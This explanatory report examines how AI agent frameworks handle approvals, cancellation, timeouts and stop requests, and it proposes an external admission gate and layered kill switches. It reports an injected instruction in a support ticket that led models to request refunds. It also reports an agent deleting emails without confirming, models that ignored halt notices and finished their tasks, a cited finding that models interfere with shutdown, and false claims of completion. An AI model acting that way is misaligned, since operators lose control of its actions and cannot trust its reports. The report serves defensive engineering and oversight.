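In all five Python frameworks, a side effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. Three of them were also tested with a coroutine, and all three stopped it cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running after cancellation.

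The timeout results vary more. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as their users would have to. In both cases the side effect occurred after the reported timeout. This is arguably not the frameworks' fault, since they don't offer a deadline, but it still affects their users. LangGraph.js also failed this test, while LlamaIndex Workflows passed. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed too, partly because it rejects timeouts on synchronous tools.

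CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished, and only then reported a timeout. This passes under Khan's definition because nothing happened after the report. But a person who sees the timeout might still send a second refund.

### The results side by side

"Fails" in this table means that Khan reproduced the failure.

| Framework | Sibling call during an approval pause | Repeat on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
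|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Fails | Fails | Fails on a thread; clean for a coroutine | Fails (deadline set by the application) |
| LangGraph.js | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Clean | Fails on a thread | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Clean | Fails on a thread; clean for a coroutine | Fails (deadline set by the application) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Clean | Fails on a thread; clean for a coroutine | Clean, or refused during set-up |
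| CrewAI | No comparable gate | Not tested | Fails | Clean, but the report comes after the action |

Khan also lists "rejection comes too late" as a separate failure, but it follows from the first column, because a rejection can't prevent a sibling's side effect that already happened during the pause. Counting it separately would make the results look worse than they are.

At least two frameworks avoid repeats on resume and late effects after a timeout, so both problems are avoidable. No framework passed the sibling test or could stop a tool running on a thread, so switching to another framework on the list wouldn't solve either of those problems.

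### How often do models trigger the sibling failure?

The sibling failure can occur only when a model requests several tool calls in one reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two read-only tools. He ran each task 100 times per model and counted how often the model requested the consequential call and a read-only call in the same reply.

Khan first sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls there. To test whether caution explained this, he removed the consequential tool from one task and left only the two harmless lookups. GPT-4o still combined them in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did so in 90, so danger was not what kept them from combining calls. When he repeated the main test through other providers, Llama's rate of combining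 calls rose to 8% and Gemini's to 2%, while DeepSeek's stayed at zero.

Then Khan connected four models to the real LangGraph, using three of the ten tasks that had produced the most combined calls. The table gives both sets of results.

| Model | Combined the calls, all ten tasks | Consequential action ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 (19%) |
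| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two different versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, the action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model combined the calls. With GPT-4o, the action also ran during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

The totals depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 attempts at the clean-up task but never in the transfer task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined them in 34 of 100 attempts at the transfer task and never in the clean-up task. A different set of three tasks could have produced a total close to zero. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often.

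#### The wiring of the live test

A bigger reason for caution is that Khan's test ran a LangGraph workflow with the approval gate on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch whenever a model combined the calls. A builder who wants approval for refunds would normally put the gate before the refund. In the random workflows, actions in that position waited all 363 times. With the gate there, the refund would have waited too, and only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause.

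The 215 runs measured how often these models combine calls on tasks chosen to provoke it, and confirmed that LangGraph doesn't hold back a parallel branch. They don't show that 18% of runs would carry out an unapproved refund in a harness with a correctly placed gate. Khan says that the perfect match between combined calls and leaks is close to what the mechanism predicts, and that the uncertainty is in how often models combine calls.

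The realistic danger is a reply with two writes, like the refund and the email, where only one has an approval rule. Khan's evidence on this is mixed.

He recorded 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o and Claude on *tau-bench*, other researchers' benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models often looked things up in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a lookup. GPT-4o put two or more writes into 9 of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

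Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs that naturally consist of two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team. The model requested both actions in a single reply in all 500 runs. Jobs with several writes seem fairly common. In tau-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two writes.

These results are consistent with each other if combining writes depends more on the task than on the model's caution. In a customer-service conversation, the model usually has to see one result before it can decide on the next change, so it makes changes one at a time. When it knows both actions from the start, it doesn't need to wait. A builder whose agent does "refund and notify" jobs should expect combined writes regularly, even if tests on ordinary conversations never produce one.

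An attacker can also cause this combination. Khan gave four models a support ticket containing an injected instruction to issue a refund, and ran each model 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went ahead during the approval pause in all 121 of these runs. The same doubt about wiring applies, since the test again ran the refund beside the gate. But the large differences between models still show that an operator can't count on the model to keep its calls separate.

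### Reports from users

Khan searched public issue trackers for cases in which users had hit the same problems. He found 13 reports that directly describe one, from the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex:

- Five concern parallel approval requests.
- Six concern work that repeated when a run resumed.
- Two concern runs that continued after a cancellation.

The reports about repeats and cancellations are useful confirmation because these users noticed the consequences. One reported that a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's test produced the same result.

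The five reports on parallel approvals are weaker evidence. They describe answers that went to the wrong request, or a task that ran again after only one of its two questions was answered. Nobody reported that a sibling's action happened while they were still deciding. Khan acknowledges this and suggests that users may not notice, or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but it's equally possible that the combination is rare in practice.

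We also can't calculate a failure rate from thirteen reports, because nobody knows how many runs these frameworks have handled. Popular frameworks collect more reports, and many users never file one. Khan excluded his own bug report from the count and treats the total as a minimum.

### Would a workflow engine do better?

Engines such as Temporal keep long-running work going through crashes, so moving an agent onto one is a natural fix to try. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), with automatic retries switched off so they couldn't cause duplicates.

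Temporal resumed without repeating a completed side effect in Khan's test. Khan let a job complete the side effect, shut down the worker during the approval wait, and had a new worker replay the whole history. Temporal avoided the repeat because it stores the results of finished jobs and returns them during a replay.

On the other three tests, Temporal behaved like the agent frameworks. A parallel job committed its side effect while the workflow's status still showed that it was waiting for a decision. Cancelling worked only for jobs that sent heartbeats. A job that overran its deadline committed after the caller had seen the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late finish.

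Khan doesn't count these as violations of Temporal's documented behavior, since the documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Still, Temporal solves only one of the four problems. That may justify using it for a new system, particularly one that has to survive crashes, but it doesn't justify rewriting an existing agent mainly to make its approvals safer.

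### What has happened since July 2026

LangGraph's maintainers had recognised part of the sibling problem before Khan's paper. One of them had opened an issue about tasks that have two questions pending at once and rerun after only one is answered, because LangGraph doesn't store a separate identity for each question. The issue was still open in July as a request for improvement. By then the maintainers had merged a partial fix for single questions and closed three related bugs, but none of this work would make an ungated sibling wait.

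How LangGraph resumes has changed between releases. The project's tracker describes two faults that appeared in the 1.1 series, but Khan found neither in version 1.2.9. Two other faults appeared in all five releases he tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. One is the unused second answer, and in the other LangGraph saves invalid data without raising an error. Test results for one version, including both the passes and the failures in the table, are therefore a weak guide to the next.

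No one seems to have independently replicated the sibling test yet. The closest work is by Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026). In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, they tested whether approved actions happen and rejected ones don't. They did not put an ungated action beside a pending approval, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Khan's main finding.

Deng and colleagues tested CrewAI version 1.15.37 and attached the approval to a step in a "Flow", a workflow that the builder lays out in advance. The action didn't happen in any of the 672 runs where the person rejected it. CrewAI can therefore hold an action before it runs, and Khan's "no gate" applies to the feedback hook that he examined in an earlier release.

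In the same tests, CrewAI failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions. It had saved the approvals, but when a run resumed at a point where parallel branches meet or the workflow chooses a route, it didn't reschedule the approved step. After the researchers fixed this in a copy of the source code, all 672 actions ran.

Google's Agent Development Kit (version 2.14.0) also lost approved work. In each of three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. Both cancellations went ahead if the approvals arrived separately, but only one did if they arrived together in one reply. This happened in every task with each of the three models tested. When Deng and colleagues replayed the same proposals through LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, they found no such loss.

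A lost approval is usually less harmful than an unapproved action, because someone will eventually notice a missing refund or other action. But if the approved action is a cancellation, such as withdrawing an order before it ships, losing the approval can let through what the person wanted to stop.

A third framework, Agno 3.1.12, carried out a bank transfer after the user had withdrawn approval for it. The user had approved the transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four relevant runs with each model, Agno made the first transfer before processing the message. The withdrawal existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing had cancelled the pending confirmation. An interface that lets people withdraw approval by typing a message needs to cancel the pending confirmation before it resumes the run.

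Some failures come from the builder's own workflow. Deng and colleagues took public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and automating tasks, and ran each one with an approval and with a rejection. Of the 59 they could compare, four carried out the action after the person clicked "Reject". Three of these never checked the response: one replied to a customer, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly and then wrote "Approved" into the record. The researchers picked workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so 4 in 59 isn't an estimate for n8n as a whole. All four would have passed a review that checked only for a visible approval step.

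## Can the model be relied on to stop when told?

An operator can try to stop an agent by telling the model to stop in the same conversation that holds its task. This works only if the model recognizes the message as an instruction and follows it by replying without another tool call. An enforced stop doesn't depend on the model's response, because the harness or another component outside the model blocks the next call whatever the model writes.

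An enforced stop and a request to the model can look the same to the person typing. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computer and control through chat. Its harness aborts the run when the user sends a phrase from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "please stop", as a message on its own. By default, other messages go to the model as "steering". According to OpenClaw, the model sees these messages at the next point where the software can insert them, and tools that are already running aren't aborted. So "stop, that's the wrong folder" presumably reaches the model as a request instead of making the harness abort the run.

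### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. In IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she is quoted telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

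These accounts are all based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but they differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

Two controls failed, and both seem to have been requests to the model. The first was the instruction to confirm before acting. Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, and she believes the size of her real one triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. The summary left out the instruction. Compaction wouldn't have removed an approval gate in the harness, because the gate isn't part of the conversation.

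The second was the series of stop messages from her phone. Until then, going by OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, OpenClaw's harness had recognised only a "/stop" command and a few single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". A message such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" therefore went to the model as a request, without the user knowing. In a version numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and other phrases, and accepted exclamation marks after them. The release note doesn't mention the incident.

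The incident is weak evidence that the model disobeyed, because a user on a phone can't tell whether the model read the stop message and carried on or the harness hadn't yet shown it the message. In either case, the user had no working Stop button within reach.

### Who decides that the loop goes on?

A request to the model relies on the way most loops normally end. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a September paper, looked at how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide after each step whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates:

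- Six of the 13, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's toolkits, end the loop when a reply contains no tool calls.
- Three give the model a special tool for finishing, such as the "final answer" tool in smolagents.
- CAMEL, and AutoGen as its tutorials set it up, look for a set phrase in the model's text.
- MetaGPT and Mastra also leave the decision to the model, but their documentation doesn't specify the signal.

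In three others (LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel and Dify), the framework's own code decides. The documentation for CrewAI didn't settle the question.

Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks by hand, so 13 of 17 isn't an estimate for all frameworks. The count also covers only the ordinary decision to continue. Several of the 13 have hard limits on steps, and some have cancel functions that work whatever the model does. But typing "stop" into the conversation triggers neither of these. It ends the loop only if the model then outputs the signal the framework looks for.

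If the model stops when told, the run may still be recorded as if it had completed its task. The coding agent OpenHands, for example, marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call.

### A halt in the middle of a server check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) measures how often models obey an instruction to stop. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes with read-only commands, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a halt notice telling it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and why it had stopped, and return control to its operator.

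In half the trials, the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it. In the other half, the same text arrived as a separate message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each ran five trials for every combination of channel and timing, or 20 trials per channel.

| Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
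| As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

After being told to halt, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. When the request came as a separate message, they typically finished the work, wrote the summary and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

The result in the first row isn't clearly a fault, because builders generally want a model to treat tool output as data, which protects against prompt injection. If an agent obeyed every halt notice in its tool output, any page it read could stop it. The result in the second row is harder to excuse, since the notice came through the channel that models normally take instructions from, and all 20 runs showed that the model had seen it.

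Munirathinam then repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the notice in the command output after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In ten trials with no halt, Gemini completed the check every time, so the stops weren't just Gemini finishing early. The OpenAI models' zero stop rate therefore doesn't carry over to other models.

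A model's behaviour at the start of a task doesn't predict its behaviour in the middle either. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, the server showed a notice at login that automated agents weren't welcome. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, but Gemini did so in only 11. An operator who tested only the login notice would have trusted the wrong model. The notice was also easy to override. When the prompt said the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials.

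Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that some frontier models go further and interfere with a shutdown in order to finish their task.

### What 120 out of 120 means

Munirathinam also tested an enforced stop, on a simulated task with six models. A small piece of code in the harness scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found it. This stopped all 120 runs, with no further tool calls. Without the code, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) after receiving the notice.

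The 23% average combines very different results. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, so the other five models together stopped in only 8 of 100. A different choice of models could have produced a very different average.

The code alone determines the 120 out of 120 result. Once it finds the notice, the model gets no further turn, so it cannot obey or disobey. A model that ignored every instruction would have produced the same score. Munirathinam calls the rate deterministic by construction, and it would make no sense to give it a margin of error as if it measured compliance.

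It is still useful as an engineering test. The code had to find the notice in real runs, with models reached through three different interfaces and sometimes requesting several calls at once, and it could have missed one. It also raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt. But those runs contained only harmless output, so they don't show what happens when an agent reads a web page that quotes the halt notice. Code that scans tool results for a fixed text would presumably stop there too. An operator's stop signal can avoid this problem by going straight to the harness.

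#### How far the results reach

Most of the models tested are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only on the simulated task. It stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs when it only received the notice, so newer models are not necessarily more likely to stop. There seem to be no published tests of plain stop requests on later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

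The samples are also small. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials, so its true stop rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

The tasks were harmless, which could have made a model either more or less likely to stop. A model might see little reason to abandon a read-only check that needs two more commands, and might take a halt more seriously while it is deleting files. But a longer task could give it more reason to carry on. Munirathinam's scoring also fails an agent that quickly wraps up and reports the halt, just as it fails one that ignores the halt. That seems strict for a disk check, but if the refund agent made two more calls before stopping, it would issue two more refunds.

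None of these limits makes a request to stop safe to rely on. To rely on one, an operator would need evidence that the particular model stops almost every time on the particular task, and would need new evidence after every model update.

### A warning that nothing acts on

The same distinction applies when the stop comes from a monitor. Many agents review their own plans before acting and may conclude that a step is unsafe. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) calls it an "enforcement gap" when the software records this verdict but runs the plan anyway.

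Wang planted a malicious step in agents' plans and used the same reviewer in two modes. The software only logged the reviewer's warnings in advisory mode, but aborted the run after any warning in enforcement mode. Across a pooled set of models, the attack succeeded in 48.3% of 203 advisory runs and 10.8% of 194 enforcement runs. Of 50 harmless tasks, enforcement mode wrongly aborted at most one per model.

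Much of this contrast follows from the design. Advisory mode ignores warnings by definition, and an aborted run counts as a blocked attack, so enforcement had to lower the attack success rate if the reviewer flagged anything. The paper's formula also fits the results poorly. It predicts that at least 29% of attacks will succeed under enforcement, because the reviewer misses about that many, but the measured rate was 10.8%. Multiplying the 48.3% of attacks that succeed without intervention by the reviewer's 29% miss rate fits better, giving about 14%, which is within the paper's margin of error.

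On a larger set of 200 tasks, attacks on Grok-4.3 succeeded 31.7% of the time even in enforcement mode, because the software often couldn't parse the reviewer's verdict. A stop that depends on a model's prose is only partly enforced, since the model still has to write something the code can recognise.

Wang also claims that no deployed framework turns such a warning into a stop. That seems too strong, because developers can already do this with the pre-call hooks in Strands Agents. It's fairer to say that someone has to write the code that connects the warning to a stop, and that without this code a monitor only logs the warning.

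### What a message to the model is still good for

A message is the right way to change an agent's direction. OpenClaw gives the example of asking a coding agent to prefer a smaller patch, where aborting the run would discard useful work.

The model's cooperation also helps with an orderly finish. The harness knows which calls ran, but the model may be the only part of the system that can explain why it had renamed three of five files and what remains to be done with the other two. Munirathinam's halt notice lets the agent take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, then give a short account of its work. The notice also includes an identifier, so the operator can later show which agent received the request and when.

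To be safe, the harness has to enforce the stop before it tells the model to stop. It can block every call with side effects, then send the message and allow the model one more reply, perhaps with read-only tools to inspect the state it left. If the final step needs a write, a person can approve that one call. If the model ignores the message, the operator then loses a few seconds and some tokens.

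The account itself needs checking. Wang and colleagues had models handle simulated telecom support cases and end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task. They compared the tags with the actual state of the system:

| Model | Correct while work was under way | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
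| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not account for a formatting fault. Astra wrapped every reply in an extra layer of code, so a harness that strictly followed the agreed format would have read none of its tags.

The middle column matters more here, because a stop usually arrives while work is under way. The models that did worst at that point gave a stage the task had already left in 82 to 90% of their readable wrong tags, typically the stage where the agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet. A stopped refund agent that made this mistake would tell the operator that no money had moved.

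Taking away an agent's tools might distort its account in the other direction, leading it to report unfinished work as complete. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because the test made both changes at once, it doesn't show how much the missing tool contributed. But a stop that blocks tools creates a similar situation, so the operator should take the list of completed actions from the harness's log and ask the model only what it was trying to do.

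## Should the check sit in the loop, in a gateway or at the resource?

An enforced stop has to act outside the model. It can act in the harness, or an operator can cut off the agent's access to the model, its tools, the services behind those tools, or the network.

### Five places to stop forty refunds

In the earlier example, the operator presses Stop at 21.5 seconds, while refund 10 is under way and refunds 11 and 12 are waiting in the same batch. Suppose each of these controls takes effect at that instant:

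| Control | Refunds that still start | What else gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | None | Work that bypasses the hook, such as a script the agent started earlier |
| Gateway before the model | 11 and 12 | Any other call in a reply the harness already has |
| Gateway before the tools | None | Calls that take another route, such as a direct request from a shell |
| Credentials withdrawn at the payment service | None, or all 30, depending on how the service checks them | Actions under any other credential |
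| Network cut | None | Changes on the agent's own machine |

Refund 10 goes through in all five cases because the payment service already has the request.

A hook in the loop has the best information, since the harness tracks which calls ran and can record a result for each. But the hook depends on the harness, so it's the wrong control if the harness has hung or the agent has found a way around it.

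A gateway before the model is a server that forwards the agent's requests to the model. When it refuses them, the agent gets no new decisions from the model, even if its harness ignores the stop signal. The harness can still run every call in the last reply, which is why refunds 11 and 12 go out. If the operator presses Stop at 25.5 seconds, while the model is replying, a gateway that checks only new requests lets that reply through, and refunds 13 to 16 follow. To prevent them, the gateway would have to cut the reply short. The gateway also doesn't stop a background script, which runs without the model, and a harness with a backup provider may switch to it when the first one stops responding.

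A gateway in front of the tools can refuse individual calls, but one call can perform many actions. If the agent writes a shell script that issues 30 refunds, the gateway receives only one call, to the shell tool. The Model Context Protocol is a natural place for such a gateway, but Khan points out that the protocol's authorisation covers who may use which tool, not whether someone has stopped the run.

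Withdrawing the agent's credentials also stops the script's refunds, because the payment service itself refuses the requests. The delay depends on whether the service looks up the credential on every request or accepts a signed token until it expires. A token valid for one more minute would allow all 30 remaining refunds. There seem to be no published measurements of how long withdrawal takes in practice for agents.

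Each agent also needs its own credentials, because withdrawing the credentials of a shared account stops every agent that uses it. Security executives quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving agents their own identities, and one says these should be separate from the identity of the person who launched the agent.

A check at the resource can also miss some actions. Munirathinam built one for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It covers creating, changing and deleting objects, as well as opening connections, but not ordinary reads, so an agent could keep listing confidential records. It also lets operations through when the check is unavailable. That suits Munirathinam's purpose of asking agents to leave without endangering the cluster, but it would be a poor default for a kill switch.

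A network cut is the bluntest of the five. The agent can still delete files on its own machine, and remote services continue any work it has already handed them, such as a scheduled payment. The cut also prevents the confirmation of refund 10 from reaching the harness, which has to record the outcome as unknown.

### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends having more than one of these controls. It published advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026 (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

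Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "'pull the plug' and halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately". The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and points to controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

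Operators may need separate ways to cut off an agent's network access and its model. Cutting the network stops a script from reaching outside services even if the script no longer needs the model, but it doesn't stop an agent that works only on local files from making new decisions. Stopping those decisions requires cutting off the model. For example, at the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no external network and uses a locally hosted model. Disconnecting the building from the internet would not affect that agent, so the operator would need another way to shut off the model.

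The NCSC recommends giving each credential the shortest workable lifetime and suggests using proxies that add credentials to requests, so that the agent never holds them. An operator can then close the proxy to new requests instead of waiting for tokens to expire.

It seems better to stop a refund agent in stages rather than all at once, first blocking new side effects, then giving calls under way a few seconds to return results, and then cutting the network. If the agent is leaking customer data, the operator should cut the network first and can work out later what happened to the interrupted calls.

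### What commercial kill switches cut

Powerful AI systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull", so companies combine several layers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, for example, can stop a running agent, prevent it from launching again on chosen machines, and cut its access to the company network (DQ Channels, *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*). An authorised administrator triggers these controls, and the product records each action.

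The first control does less than its name suggests, because according to DQ Channels it currently stops execution at a gateway, with termination on the machine itself planned next. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* nevertheless repeats CrowdStrike's claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs. Until termination on the machine is available, a local command that is already running may well continue.

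JetStream Security's product works on credentials instead. The company's *JetStream Releases Surgical “AI Kill Switch” to Shut Down Individual Agents* (2026) describes revoking one agent's access rights while other agents keep running, and says the operator can reverse this. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes two more products. Straiker's can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

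A buyer should ask how soon each control takes effect and what happens to calls already under way. "Revoked" could mean that the next request fails or only that the next login fails.

### One at a time, leak or ask

Commercial kill switches stop the whole agent, but an approval check has to hold one action, such as a refund, while the agent's other work continues. A firewall rule can't do this because it only controls which services the agent can reach. When one of several parallel calls is held, Khan's argument leaves only three options: hold the other calls too, let them proceed, or send every side effect through an *admission gate*.

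The argument assumes that calls in the same step can run at the same time and that each can take effect independently. It also assumes that an approval gate pauses only its own branch, and that nobody can answer the approval request until the step has returned control to the application.

Under these assumptions, an email can reach its commit point and go out while a refund in the same step waits for the manager's decision, unless something makes the email wait too. If the step's own schedule does this, side effects run one at a time behind the approval. Otherwise, a component outside that schedule, the admission gate, has to hold the email.

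The argument is valid, but it mostly classifies the possible designs. Khan presents it as a map of the options, not a formal impossibility result. A framework that never runs two side effects in the same step falls outside the argument's assumptions and doesn't need a gate for this problem.

The argument also allows a framework to build the gate into its own code, provided it checks the gate before every side effect and the gate's decisions don't depend on the step's schedule. Khan prefers an external gate because many companies run several frameworks in several versions, and a built-in fix would have to be added to each one and still work after every update. That is a good reason for a large company, but a team with one framework and a handful of tools may find a built-in gate simpler, since an external one is another service to keep running.

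### The gate's order of decisions

Khan built an external gate called SoundGate. Before a tool performs a side effect, a small piece of code around it (a *wrapper*) sends the gate three things: the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then decides in this order:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if the run is cancelled:         return REFUSED_CANCELLED
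    if (run, key) was released:      return REFUSED_DUPLICATE
    if (run, key) was rejected:      return REFUSED_REJECTED
    if needs_approval:               hold the action; return HELD
    record (run, key) as released;   return RELEASE
```

The gate checks for cancellation first, so if a thread is still running after a cancel and tries to pay, the gate refuses. It checks for duplicates before it asks for approval, so when a framework reruns a task that has already paid a refund, the gate refuses the second payment without asking the manager again. If the agent resubmits an action that was rejected, the gate refuses it again without prompting anyone.

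When a person approves a held action, the gate checks again that nobody has cancelled the run. Cancelling a run also discards any actions the gate is holding for it. Reads don't go through the gate and continue while an action is held, so the agent may base its next plan on information that the held action would change.

If the gate follows the steps in the printed order, a tool can submit a refund that needs approval, then get it released by submitting it again with `needs_approval` switched off. Khan found this bug through randomised tests during development and fixed it in the code, but the printed steps don't include the fix. An implementation based on them should first check whether the gate is already holding the action.

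A more important limit is that the gate doesn't track whether a run is paused. It reliably holds actions marked as needing approval, but a pause for one of them doesn't hold back unmarked actions in the same step. In the earlier example, the refund had an approval rule and the email telling the customer about it did not, so this gate would still release the email. To prevent that, the builder has to mark the email too, which gives the manager two decisions to make.

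The gate also cannot stop an action after releasing it. If a stop arrives between the release and the commit point, the refund goes through anyway, so the harness still has to wait for released actions to finish before it reports a cancellation.

Actions with several stages need several releases. For a card payment, the builder can submit the authorisation and the capture separately and ask for approval before the capture. If the manager then refuses, the customer's money stays reserved until someone lifts the hold, because the gate doesn't undo the authorisation.

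### Who should create the idempotency key

The key the gate uses to recognise a repeated action is an *idempotency key*. It has to stay the same when software repeats an action and differ between separate actions. Khan describes three ways to create one, each with its own difficulties:

| Where the key comes from | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builder names the business action | `refund:order-1234` | Two genuine partial refunds on one order look like a repeat |
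| Software computes a fingerprint of the arguments | A hash of the order number and amount | An email that the model rewords looks new |
| The framework supplies its identifier for the call | The tool call's ID | A framework that creates a new ID when it reruns a task makes the repeat look new |

Khan used the first method in his integrations, and it seems the best choice for payments because the builder knows what counts as the same refund. A refund request number would work better than an order number, since one order can have several refunds. The model shouldn't generate the key, because it could easily generate a different one when it retries.

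If the key changes on every attempt, the duplicate check doesn't work and the customer may get two refunds. If the key is too broad, the gate blocks a genuine second refund as a duplicate, which someone will probably notice. Khan describes both as safe failures because the gate never releases the same key twice. That seems too generous for changing keys, since two refunds cost the shop the same whether or not their keys match.

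The gate compares keys only within one run, so that unrelated runs can't block each other's actions. If the operator stops the refund agent and a colleague later starts a new run with the same list of customers, the gate would let all the completed refunds through again. The payment service should therefore receive a separate idempotency key that doesn't depend on the run.

The gate also records an action as released before the tool performs it. If the tool crashes in between, the refund never happens, but the gate refuses every retry in that run as a duplicate. As with any unknown outcome, someone has to check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

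The gate receives only the key, not the arguments, so an approval of `refund:order-1234` doesn't limit the refund to a particular amount. If the amount matters, either the key has to include it or the wrapper has to compare it with the amount the manager saw.

### Zero leaks in 1,200 runs

Khan tested the gate in the same live-model runs that had produced 215 unapproved actions. When the consequential action had to go through the gate, it did not happen during the approval pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

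Only 215 of those runs tested whether the gate could prevent a leak, because in the other 985 the model never made the combination of calls that causes one. The test also marked the action as needing approval and then rejected it, so a gate that followed its own rules could only score zero. Like the 120 out of 120 for the enforced halt, the result shows that the parts worked together with real models. It is not a success rate for approvals in general.

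The tests on different frameworks are more informative because the gate had to fit six designs. It blocked every failure Khan had found in the frameworks, without changes to their source code. LangGraph still reran its task after an approval, but the gate blocked the second side effect. CrewAI still kept the caller waiting past the deadline, but the late action no longer happened. The same wrapper also held a parallel action on the workflow engine Temporal.

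A gate that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so Khan also checked whether legitimate work got through. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, the gate released all 20 of the agent's writes. The test setup approved every write immediately and the sample is small, so the result mainly rules out obvious failures.

The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. As Khan acknowledges, it is harder to find every tool in a real codebase that needs one than to write the wrapper. All of these results come from his tests of his own software.

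### One forgotten tool

The main objection to the gate is that it protects only the tools that use it. If a developer adds a gift-card tool and forgets the wrapper, the agent can issue gift cards while the run is paused or after someone has cancelled it. Because these calls bypass the gate, its log shows no sign of the problem.

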